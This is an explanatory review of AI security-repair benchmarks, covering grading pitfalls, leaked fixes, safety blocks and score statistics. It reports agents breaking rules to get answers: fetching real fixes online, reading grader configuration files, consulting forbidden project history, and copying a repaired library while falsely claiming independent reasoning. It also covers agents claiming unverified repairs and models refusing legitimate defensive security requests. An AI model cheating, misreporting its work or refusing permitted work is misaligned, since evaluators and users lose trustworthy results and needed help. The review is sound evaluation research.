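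Giving the agent the proof-of-concept (PoC) source code helped with 16 more of the 62 Go bugs, but only four more patches passed the maintainers' tests. The grader runs the same PoC, so the agent had in effect seen part of the grading check in advance. The C and C++ agents gained nothing from their PoC files. Le and colleagues attribute this to the files being unreadable, but those agents already had a sanitizer report and stopped 23 of 25 crashes without the PoC files, so they had little room to improve.

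A newer model made a larger difference to the maintainers' tests. With build instructions but no PoC, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases and passed the maintainers' tests in 60.7%, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. By the paper's own figures, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 points between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.7, and the share passing the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9, although the paper describes the second rate as rising much more slowly than the first. The gap between the two rates narrowed but is still wide, at 29.5 points. Some of it may come from sound patches that differ from what the maintainers' tests expect.

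### Failures the agent did not cause

The researchers found some of the nine pitfalls only when a run went wrong. In one case, Claude Code took tens of minutes longer than its commands needed, and nothing in the agent's transcript explained why. The researchers found that Claude Code was sending each command to a smaller model for a safety check. Their system had no connection to that model, so every check hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. At that rate, an agent loses an hour after 30 commands, which is the entire time limit for an attempt in CWE-bench. The delay does the most harm on large projects, where an agent has to run many commands, so an evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model is bad at large projects.

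In another case, an agent correctly repaired a flaw in Fiber, a web framework written in Go, and then extended one of the project's tests to cover it. The grader could not apply the maintainers' changes to the same test file because the text no longer matched, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts can affect about 32% of the bugs in a complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before they apply the maintainers' version. They also recommend that evaluators report broken grading steps separately from bad patches.

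The researchers also checked 13 existing benchmarks and datasets for the same nine pitfalls. Only five were designed for agents or had been widely used with them, and none of those five dealt with all nine pitfalls. Six of the 13 supplied the project's full history, and none blocked the agent's network connection. CWE-bench, which the survey does not cover, limits the agent's network access to the API through which the harness calls the model.

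Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* draws on the study to suggest questions for buyers of repair tools. They should ask what the grader checked, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what instructions the prompt contained about building the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts. If a vendor cannot answer these questions, buyers cannot compare its score with another vendor's.

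### Leaked answers

When a benchmark uses old flaws, the fixes already exist. Le and colleagues describe three ways in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, found them:

- **Web search:** While repairing a Go package called xz, the agent made four web requests straight after reading the bug report. The last one fetched the real fix. The harness allows such requests by default.
- **Project history:** A bug report for bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, mentioned an earlier related bug. The agent searched the history for that bug, found a change that also solved the new one, and followed it almost line for line.
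- **A configuration file:** In an early version of the researchers' harness, the agent could open the folder where the grader kept its files. A configuration file there gave the location of the real fix, and the agent's edits matched it exactly.

The patches copied from the web and from the project's history passed both the PoC and the maintainers' tests. A stricter verifier would not have caught them, because the copied fixes were correct. Switching off the search tool is not enough to prevent copying, since an agent with a command line can still download the page that contains the fix.

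Leaks also mislead developers who train new models on successful attempts, because training on copied fixes that pass rewards models for looking for the answer. Training also discourages good work when a correct patch fails because of a clash.

It is hard to say how common leaks are. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its own evaluation records in 2025 and found few successful cases. OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and no other model used this method successfully. CAISI also discovered that it had once left the answer to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file, where agents found it.

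Endor Labs (2026), a company that sells tools for securing code, reported a far higher rate on its extended version of SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 secure-coding tasks from Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). In each task, a feature that once had a vulnerability has been removed from a project, and the agent must write it again from a description. Endor Labs found that agents consulted the project's history in 163 of the 200 tasks, despite explicit instructions not to.

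This finding comes from a vendor, Endor Labs, and covers one combination of model and harness, which *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) identifies as Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-Agent. The company's later audit, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), lists 11 confirmed cases of cheating for that model in Claude Code and none in Cursor, another coding tool. Endor Labs had strengthened its prompt and may have counted differently, so the audit does not refute the earlier figure, but it suggests that the harness and the prompt matter a great deal.

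The audit also found that blocking one way to look up a fix leaves others open. In a task based on Mako, a Python library, the instructions prohibited using the project's history or the web. Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the repaired library in a folder meant for testing. Immediately after reading it, the agent wrote that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", although its transcript up to then contained no such reasoning. It then copied the code character for character. Benchmarks with injected flaws carry a similar risk, because comparing the code with the project's original version reveals what was changed.

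### When is reading the history cheating?

Engineers routinely read a project's history. Suppose someone repaired the file server's download handler last year by adding a path check, and an engineer now finds the same fault in the preview handler. Ignoring last year's repair would waste time. But if her copy of the history somehow included next week's repair of the preview handler, copying that repair would show nothing about her skill.

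CAISI makes about the same distinction. It calls it "solution contamination" when an agent relies on information that the evaluator did not intend to provide and that would not exist in the real situation. By this standard, it is cheating to read a later fix but usually not an earlier one. The bluemonday agent seems to have copied a repair from an earlier bug. Le and colleagues accept that a human developer would have done the same, but they still count it as a leak because a benchmark that supplies the answer cannot measure whether the agent could have worked it out.

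The agent had less excuse in the Endor Labs case, because the history contained the code it had to write and it had instructions not to look there. Breaking that rule is a fault even where reading history would otherwise be sensible, because a company that lets an agent work on its code needs it to respect limits. But the fault is disobedience, which a benchmark should report separately from the agent's ability to write secure code.

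Fixes recalled from training data are harder to judge, because it is unclear whether an agent can choose not to remember a fix in the way it can choose not to open a file. Of the 182 cases of cheating that Endor Labs confirmed in its audit, 137 involved models that had apparently reproduced a fix from their training data. The evidence included long comments copied word for word and CVE identifiers that did not appear in the task. Compagna treats this as cheating because the prompt required the agent's own reasoning, but concedes that human developers also rely on what they have seen before.

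Designers can avoid most of these disputes by removing the answer. Le and colleagues delete the project's history and start a new one that contains only the vulnerable version. This also removes earlier repairs that an engineer could legitimately use. Deleting only the changes made after the vulnerable version would be more realistic, but it would leave in cases like bluemonday.

### Ability and permission

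An attempt can also end because the model refuses the request or a filter run by its provider blocks it. In CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count such an attempt as a failure. Artificial Analysis labels safety blocks separately from successes in its Cyber Index chart. If an evaluator counts blocks as failures, the score depends on the provider's restrictions for that user as well as the model's ability.

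Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, the provider blocks 10, and the agent solves 60.

- With blocks counted as failures, the score is 60 / 100 = 60%.
- With blocks excluded, it is 60 / 90 = 66.7%.

The 60% score is the relevant one for a company that plans to use the model through an ordinary account, since the same filter will block its own engineers. A security team whose approved access would lift those blocks can use the 66.7% instead, but that figure is an estimate that assumes the agent would have solved the blocked tasks at the same rate as the others. Without blocks, its score could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, depending on how many of the ten blocked tasks it could solve.

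The choice can also change a ranking. A second agent that solves 62 tasks without any blocks ranks ahead of the first if blocked tasks count as failures, but behind it if they are excluded. Excluding them can reward refusal. An agent that declined the 50 hardest of 100 tasks and solved 45 of the rest would score 90%.

Testers need to turn a model's safeguards off to assess how dangerous it is. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* that the UK's AI Security Institute did this in its hardest simulated attack on a company network, which two OpenAI models completed.

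### Trusted access

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that block fewer requests from approved security professionals, so the same model can now have several scores. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October 2026. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or a client's. Specialized Access is for testing high-risk systems such as power grids.

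Anthropic tried Claude Opus 5.5 under different levels on CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out attacks in several stages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results of five attempts at each of ten challenges, from which the two scores follow:

| Access | Blocked | Succeeded | Score with blocks as failures | Score with blocks excluded |
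|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 0 | 0% | None |
| Defense | 46 | 4 | 8% | 100% |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 | 68% | 68% |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded in 67.6% of attempts, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Neither score under Defense Access is close to that figure. Counting blocked attempts as failures gives a very low score, while excluding them gives 100%, because the few attempts the filter did not block all happened to succeed.

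The safeguards are meant to stop attacks like these, so a repair benchmark should trigger far fewer blocks. Anthropic told customers that its public models may still review code, patch known issues and look for vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns. But it also wrote that their safeguards "block most cyber work" and that it was still trying to reduce false alarms. The filter should allow a task that supplies a known flaw and requires a patch, but a task that requires the agent to find the flaw and write a PoC looks more like an attack, and the filter may not be able to determine who owns the code.

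A model may refuse security work even without a company's filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the company's filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for security work. On a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals of these requests therefore came from its training rather than the filters.

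An evaluator who wants to remove such refusals may therefore have to switch to a different model, whose skills may also differ. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding severe new flaws in one of OpenAI's internal tests but worse in another, which also graded written vulnerability reports. OpenAI thinks the reports were sometimes too short. A higher score for GPT-5.6-Cyber on a repair benchmark could come from fewer refusals, its extra training, or both.

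### Refusals of defensive requests

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and Axios reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*) that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Measurements of these refusals are rarer than complaints about them, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which had a legitimate purpose.

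The refusal rate varied widely with the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused students who said they had permission more often than those who didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the wording itself caused some of the refusals.

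The models refused half of the requests that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of permission. This is the most striking result but also the least well supported. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained suspicious words and that about ten of those also claimed permission, so the 50% is based on roughly five refusals.

The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and refusal rates probably differ for current ones. The researchers also counted vague or unhelpful answers as refusals, and they studied single questions to a chatbot without tools. Students in the competition could reword a question and try again, but an agent's instructions in a benchmark are fixed, so a phrase that triggers the filter in one attempt is likely to do so in all four.

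## How well do agents find and fix flaws they are told nothing about?

A company that asks an agent to audit its file server usually doesn't yet know whether the server has a flaw, so it can't supply a bug report or a line number. In CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues imitate this situation by giving the agent a repository and an instruction that asks for an audit and describes the threat model. The instruction omits the weakness, its location and the number of places affected. The agent has one hour and no internet access. If it runs out of time, the verifier grades the repairs made so far.

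Collinear AI (2026), a Californian company that builds tests and training material for AI models, launched the benchmark in September with 100 tasks covering 54 CWEs. Gonzalez (2026) announced a larger version in *CWE-bench v2* on 3 November, and the paper followed a week later. The larger version has 250 tasks covering 185 CWEs and eight programming languages. The top score was 47% in September and 67.1% in November, but both the tasks and the models changed, so the rise does not measure progress. The Artificial Analysis Cyber Index dates from September, before the larger version was released.

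### How the researchers make a task

Each task begins with a real open-source project that has a published CVE. The researchers add new vulnerabilities to the code, then write attack tests that exploit them, functionality tests for the program's normal behavior, and a reference patch. They accept a task only if the reference patch passes both kinds of test and the unrepaired code fails.

The researchers also check that the verifier rejects the developers' published fix for the original CVE. In the file server, the original flaw might be in the download handler, and the researchers might add the same mistake to the archive handler. An agent that recognised the project and reproduced the published fix would leave the archive handler vulnerable and score zero.

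Something similar happened in the first version of the benchmark, in a task about token revocation, where a server cancels a login credential. According to Collinear AI, three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented code paths and missed the one the researchers had added. The company concludes that the agents recognised the known flaw but failed to work out where else it appeared. Alternatively, the agents may have found the documented paths by reading the code and then stopped searching too soon, which would be poor auditing without any memorisation.

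The researchers used panels of AI judges to look for verifiers that were too lenient or too strict. Each judge received the instruction, an explanation of the injected flaw and the reference patch. It then examined an agent's patch in its own copy of the repository, where it could build the project and run the verifier. A judge approved a patch only if it closed the flaw, kept normal behaviour, blocked variants of the attack, left the grading mechanism alone, and produced a program that built and ran.

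When the panel and the verifier disagreed, a person reviewed the attempt. The researchers added attack tests to catch incomplete repairs that these reviews showed had passed, and replaced checks that assumed the structure of the reference patch with tests of behaviour. They also reviewed every task by hand, partly to confirm that an agent could infer each graded behaviour from the instruction. This should prevent a verifier from failing a sound patch over an unspecified error code.

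This method is less likely to reveal a mistake that the judges and the verifier share, because they would not disagree. The paper does not estimate how many correct patches the final verifiers reject or how many wrong ones they accept. Other researchers could estimate both rates from the 100 public tasks, since the release includes the verifiers and the agents' final patches.

Injecting flaws also makes the tasks less like ordinary audits. Every repository contains a flaw, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent leaves sound code alone. An agent that rewrites dozens of harmless functions loses no points if the attacks fail and the functionality tests pass, although an engineer would have to review those changes. Flaws that researchers add may also be easier or harder to notice than mistakes that developers overlooked, and the paper includes no natural flaws for comparison.

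### Results for eleven agents

Each agent attempted every task four times, with its model set to high reasoning effort. The last column shows the average cost of using the model per attempt.

| Model | Harness | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@1, public tasks | Pass@1, held-out tasks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1% | 79.2% | 67.2% | 67.0% | $1.85 |
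| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1% | 78.8% | 64.8% | 67.0% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0% | 77.2% | 67.8% | 63.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | 63.8% | 64.5% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | 57.0% | 58.0% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7% | 71.2% | 55.5% | 54.2% | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | OpenCode | 47.3% | 64.4% | 52.0% | 44.2% | $0.43 |
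| Mistral Large 4 | OpenCode | 45.6% | 60.4% | 46.2% | 45.2% | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 45.4% | 64.8% | 45.0% | 45.7% | $2.06 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 45.3% | 64.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | 44.0% | 40.7% | $0.58 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads, but Meta's Muse Wonder, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are within three points of it. Each score reflects a model and its harness together. Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 Astra ran in their own developers' coding tools, while the other eight models ran in OpenCode. In BountyBench, changing the harness moved repair scores by tens of points. Muse Wonder came within a point of the lead in OpenCode, so a model evidently doesn't need its developer's own tool to score well. The table doesn't show how Claude Opus 5.5 would do in OpenCode, or how much DeepSeek would gain from a better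 harness. Safety blocks count as failures, and the paper does not report how many there were.

Agents rank similarly on the public and held-out tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.82. An agent's two scores differ by 2.7 points on average, but some agents score higher on the held-out tasks, so the average advantage on the public tasks is only 0.7 points. The held-out tasks should become more useful as developers train on the public ones, because a future model that does much better on the public tasks has probably learned from them in training.

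Outsiders cannot inspect the held-out tasks, which make up 60% of the benchmark, so they have to trust Collinear AI, which tests other agents on request. The company builds training environments and graded training data for leading models. Its chief executive, Nazneen Rajani, is one of the paper's authors and says the benchmark gives model builders a signal about "what to improve next". A test that every model often fails is good advertising for these products. Training on similar tasks from the same company could also raise a model's score more than it improves the model's general skill at repair. Neither the paper nor the press release states whether any of the models' developers are Collinear's customers. Scores on the public tasks are similar, which is some reassurance because anyone can recompute them from the released records.

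DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.6% at $0.04 an attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1% at $1.85, about 46 times the price. Every other agent cost more and scored lower than at least one of these two.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that repair is now cheap enough to run routinely instead of only in periodic audits. But their figures include only the cost of running the model. About 42% of DeepSeek's attempts failed, and paying an engineer to check every patch would soon cost more than running either model.

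### Why extra attempts help less than expected

Claude Opus 5.5 fails 32.9% of its attempts. If attempts were independent and every task were equally hard, it would fail the same task four times in a row only about 1.2% of the time, and its pass@4 would be

1 − (1 − 0.671)⁴ = 98.8%

The real figure is 79.2%. The same assumptions predict how many of the 250 tasks it should pass every time, sometimes or never:

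| Result of four attempts | Prediction for Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all four | 51 | 132 | 138 | 92 |
| Passed one to three | 196 | 66 | 44 | 92 |
| Passed none | 3 | 52 | 68 | 66 |

Claude Opus 5.5 failed 52 tasks on every attempt, whereas the calculation predicts three. Its failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. An agent that doesn't realise on its first attempt that the archive handler opens files will probably miss this on its second too. Safety blocks would also cluster on particular tasks.

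GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on more tasks than any other agent. It passed some attempts and failed others on only 44 tasks, so it gained little from retries. DeepSeek's pass@1 was 6.6 points lower than Astra's, but its pass@4 was higher, at 73.6% to 72.8%. That higher pass@4 is useful only to a company that can tell which patches work.

Recognising a successful attempt is hard when nobody knows what the flaw is. In CWE-bench, the verifier identifies successful attempts by running attack tests written by the people who planted the flaw. The owner of an unaudited file server has no such tests, and a patch that fixes two of three vulnerable handlers may look as convincing as one that fixes all three. The owner might therefore choose the wrong patch, so pass@4 is an upper limit on what four attempts would achieve for them.

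Different agents together solve more tasks than any one of them alone. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 tasks at least once, and together they solved 226. All three solved 159 of these, exactly two solved 44, and only one solved 23. The other eight agents solved only four tasks that these three did not, and no agent solved the last 20.

The researchers suggest combining agents for this reason. But they did not test what one agent could do with 12 attempts at each task, the total the three leaders made together. Some of the gain may come simply from trying more often. Twelve attempts would also cost about $33 per task and leave the owner with up to 12 patches to choose from.

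### Differences between types of weakness

Every task targets a single CWE, though the flaw may occur in several places. A project can also have flaws that the researchers did not inject, and an agent that repairs one uses up part of its hour and gets no credit.

Because many of the 185 CWEs fall outside the OWASP Top 10, the researchers sorted them into ten classes of their own. They then sorted the rest of the CWE list in the same way, to measure how much of each class the benchmark covers:

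| Class | Tasks | Active CWEs in the benchmark | Active CWEs in the class | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 27 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Input validation and parsing | 25 | 18 | 98 | 18% |
| Memory and resource safety | 40 | 33 | 135 | 24% |
| Access control | 29 | 20 | 124 | 16% |
| Authentication and sessions | 23 | 17 | 55 | 31% |
| Cryptography and secrets | 28 | 23 | 56 | 41% |
| Trust boundaries and request handling | 18 | 14 | 43 | 33% |
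| Supply chain and data integrity | 18 | 13 | 29 | 45% |
| Information exposure and logging | 25 | 14 | 60 | 23% |
| Error handling and logic flaws | 17 | 11 | 54 | 20% |
| All ten classes | 250 | 183 | 694 | 26% |

Two of the benchmark's 185 CWEs are missing from these counts because the October 2026 edition of the list marks them as deprecated.

The agents did worst on trust boundaries and authentication. Trust boundaries concern which outside data and requests a program should accept. The average agent passed 44.7% of attempts on trust boundaries and 46.5% on authentication, and the best agent in each class passed 58.3% and 59.8%. Cryptography and supply-chain flaws were among the easiest, and GPT-6 Astra passed 79.5% of the former and 77.8% of the latter. This may be because a weak encryption method is often visible by name in the code, whereas a missing rule about whom to trust leaves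 nothing unusual to notice. Missed rules of this kind also caused about a fifth of the failures in SecProbe.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues stress that no agent leads in all ten classes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each have the best score in three classes, Gemini 4 Argon is best in two, and Muse Wonder is best in one and ties with Claude in another. Four equally skilled agents would produce much the same pattern, because each would lead two or three classes by luck. Some classes have only 17 or 18 tasks, so one task can move a score by almost six points. The results are therefore weak evidence that any of these agents has a real speciality, though they are a good reason not to assume that the overall leader is best at everything.

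Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score in three of the five language groups: C and C++ (75.0%), JavaScript and TypeScript (65.3%), and Java (62.5%). Muse Wonder leads in Go with 69.0% and ties with GPT-6 Astra in Python at 58.6%. The language groups may contain different mixes of weaknesses, so the low Python score doesn't necessarily mean that flaws in Python code are harder to repair.

The full CWE list has 956 active entries, and CWE-bench covers 19% of them. Another 262 are outside the ten classes, including 115 about code quality and 102 about hardware design. The researchers exclude code-quality weaknesses such as dead code because no attack test could distinguish a repaired program from an unrepaired one. They think hardware flaws could be added by using simulations instead of attacks on a running program.

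Counting CWEs gives a rare weakness the same weight as a common one, so 19% is not the share of real vulnerabilities that the benchmark represents. For the same reason, 67.1% does not estimate the share of real flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 would repair. The benchmark also cannot measure skill on individual CWEs, because at least 120 of the 185 appear in only one task.

### Placing agents and tasks on one scale

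The researchers also analysed the results with a Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory. It is the same model that explained why repair and exploit scores cannot be subtracted, rearranged to give the chance p that an agent passes a task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of passing. In the model, an agent's four attempts at a task are independent, and each passes with probability p. The researchers used all the results to estimate one ability for each agent and one difficulty for each task.

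Every agent attempted every task four times, so the agents rank in the same order by estimated ability as by pass@1. The analysis also places agents and tasks on a common scale, on which the agents form three tiers. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the four leaders, 61% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7, and 42% for the other five. On a task two units harder, the predicted chances are about 31%, 17% and 9%.

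The order of the top four agents could easily change with a different set of tasks. The researchers refitted the model 300 times to resampled versions of the results, a method known as bootstrapping, to get an interval for each agent's ability. The intervals of the top four overlap. A rough calculation from the table of four-attempt results supports this. If the 250 tasks are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 67.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 has a 95% margin of about five points in each direction, which is wider than the gap between first and fourth place.

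Every agent took the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison can detect differences between agents even when their intervals overlap. The paper gives enough detail to do this for one pair at pass@4. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. If each of those 50 tasks were equally likely to favor either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Claude therefore probably solves more tasks in four attempts, although one such result is less surprising because the four leaders form six possible pairs.

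The Rasch model assigns each agent a single ability, so it cannot represent an agent that is strong in cryptography and weak in authentication. It also cannot represent differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar abilities, so the Rasch model predicts mixed results on similar numbers of tasks, but the actual numbers were 66 and 44.

The model predicts that Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, has a success rate below 50% on 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78), about a quarter of the benchmark. Stronger agents could therefore still improve on the current scores. Difficulty is most uncertain for the 20 tasks that no agent solved, because each could be slightly too hard for these agents or far beyond them.

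## What do tests of finding and reproducing flaws add?

In CWE-bench, an agent submits only a patch. It doesn't have to explain what was wrong or show that anyone could trigger the flaw, and the benchmark doesn't count its false alarms. The owner of the file server would want to know all of this before accepting a change, and other benchmarks measure parts of it. Some compare an agent's reports with a list of known flaws, and others require a PoC.

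### Precision and recall

Suppose experts have listed ten flaws in the file server's code. An agent submits eight reports, and six of them match flaws on the list. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 6/8, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the listed flaws that it found, is 6/10, or 60%. An agent can easily raise one while lowering the other. If it reported only the flaw it was most sure of, it could reach 100% precision with 10% recall.

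Suppose one of the two unmatched reports describes a real flaw that the experts missed. A grader that relies only on the list counts it as a false alarm. A grader that investigates and accepts it raises the agent's precision to 7/8, or 87.5%. Recall stays at 60% either way because it covers only the ten listed flaws, even though the agent found seven of at least eleven.

A list can also include flaws that don't exist. According to one EVMbench entry that OpenZeppelin rejected, a trader could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. In fact, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the contract rejects the second. An agent that correctly ignored this entry would score lower on recall.

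### DeepsecBench

For DeepsecBench, Ubl and Dodds took an open-source project as it stood just before its developers fixed a large number of vulnerabilities. They selected 50 files that serve as entry points to the program and built a list of 231 findings that people had judged. They don't say who judged the findings or how they match an agent's reports to the list, and a lenient matching rule would raise every model's recall.

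A language model judges any report that matches nothing on the list. Its verdict affects precision but not recall. The precision figures may be too high, since language models that graded patches tended to accept wrong ones.

The score combines precision (P) and recall (R), with more weight on recall:

score = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

The agent with 75% precision and 60% recall would score 62.5. If the two figures were swapped, it would score 71.4. Ubl and Dodds ran each model three times and published the median results, a selection of which follows:

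| Model and reasoning effort | Recall | Precision | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 30.7% | 96.3% | 35.58 | $55.98 | 3 h 39 min |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 28.1% | 88.0% | 32.57 | $127.93 | 2 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 24.7% | 70.5% | 28.36 | $31.96 | 47 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 21.2% | 94.3% | 25.10 | $17.95 | 31 min |
| Kimi K3, high | 14.7% | 77.1% | 17.56 | $12.38 | 1 h 59 min |
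| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 5.6% | 81.3% | 6.91 | $7.56 | 19 min |

Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed 160 of the 231 findings, but nearly all of its reports were right. False alarms have little effect on the score. If half of the model's reports had been false alarms, it would still have scored 33.3 and kept first place. Ubl and Dodds defend the weighting by arguing that a missed vulnerability stays unfixed, whereas a false alarm doesn't make the code less secure.

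A false alarm can do so indirectly, however. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that false alarms take up engineers' time and make teams distrust the findings that matter. Its Deception Benchmark uses 14,822 code samples to test whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. *Proof Not Promises*, an article by engineers at the payments company Block, criticizes most comparisons of code scanners for omitting such code. According to *Introducing dfbench v1*, the security company depthfirst also tests this skill separately, with 27 examples on which agents have to validate findings.

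The low recall on DeepsecBench partly reflects how long the models searched. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after 19 minutes, even at maximum effort, while Claude Opus 5 continued for more than two and a half hours. Recall also depends on the code being searched. Appen's *Security Benchmark* uses a list of 141 flaws in 41 test programs. Two reviewers compiled the list independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall of the 21 models tested, at 62.4%, compared with 5.6% on DeepsecBench. Neither figure predicts what share of the flaws in another company's code the model would find.

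Vercel keeps the project, the files and the findings secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Ubl and Dodds argue that a model that had memorised the fixes would find nearly everything, and none did. That rules out wholesale memorisation, but memory may still have helped. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the list. All the findings come from one project, and the top two models are only six findings apart, so their order could easily change on another project. Vercel also has a commercial interest in regular scanning, since it offers a scanning tool and sells access to the models.

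A model can also submit a correct report without reasoning correctly. In *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), the security company Semgrep audited its own benchmark to see whether a model's score reflected real reasoning or a lucky shortcut. Requiring a PoC makes luck less of a problem, because the agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

### From CyberGym to CyberGym-E2E

With a PoC, the grader can run the program and see whether it crashes, rather than decide whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw. *CyberGym* applied this method in 2025, asking agents to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from descriptions with a median length of 24 words. The agent's input must crash the version before the developers' fix but not the version after it. The best agent managed this in 11.9% of tasks, which later models have far exceeded.

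The researchers preferred reproduction to open-ended discovery because discovery depends heavily on luck. They cite advice from fuzzing research to run each experiment 30 times, for 24 hours each time, which would be very expensive with AI agents. Reproduction is cheaper to measure, but the agent has much less searching to do because it is given a description of the flaw.

CyberGym-E2E, which Shi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, removes the description and adds repair. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects, whose median size is about 613,000 lines of code. The developers' median fix changed just seven lines. The agent knows that the project contains a vulnerability and that a sanitizer will check the program, but it has to find the flaw itself. The grader then checks its work in stages:

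1. The agent's PoC must crash the unpatched program.
2. The same PoC must no longer crash the program after the agent's patch.
3. The patched program must pass the developers' functionality tests.
4. The original PoC from OSS-Fuzz should no longer crash the patched program.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three stages. The fourth stage is diagnostic and checks whether the agent's patch also stops the crash the task is based on. No stage checks finding separately, because causing a crash shows that the agent found something.

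Shi and colleagues also ran a patch-only version, in which the agent receives the original PoC and the crash report. These are the results for their newest models, with a limit of 90 minutes per task and, except in the last column, $10:

| Result | GPT-5.4 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-only version passed | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
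| PoC works | 67.9% | 47.4% | 39.7% | 66.3% |
| Patch stops own PoC | 66.2% | 44.3% | 39.5% | 65.0% |
| Tests also pass | 65.9% | 43.8% | 37.9% | 62.6% |
| Original PoC also stopped | 22.2% | 20.5% | 15.7% | 26.2% |

Most failures happen because the agent doesn't produce a working PoC. GPT-5.4 failed to produce one in 32% of tasks, but when it did, it passed the next two stages 97% of the time. Older models failed more often at the patching stage. On the benchmark's first 615 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex produced a PoC in 30.2% and a successful patch in 20.7%.

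Finding flaws also depends much more on the budget than repairing them does. Without the $10 cost limit, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working PoCs for 66.3% of the tasks instead of 39.7%, while its patch-only score rose by less than two points. The limit therefore understates how well an expensive model would find flaws for a company willing to spend more.

To see why agents failed, Shi and colleagues read 200 records of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts. Some agents found the right part of the code but couldn't trace how an input would reach it. Others filled their context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) with long files, or gave up after a few wrong guesses. Agents also claimed to have repaired flaws without checking the repairs, which the grader's own runs exposed.

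In the fourth stage, only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful patches also stopped the original PoC, so the results depend heavily on which flaws count. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to agents finding other vulnerabilities, which they count as successes because a real project may have several. But some of the patches that didn't stop the original PoC may have been incomplete repairs of the intended flaw that passed because the agent's own PoC was too narrow to expose the weakness.

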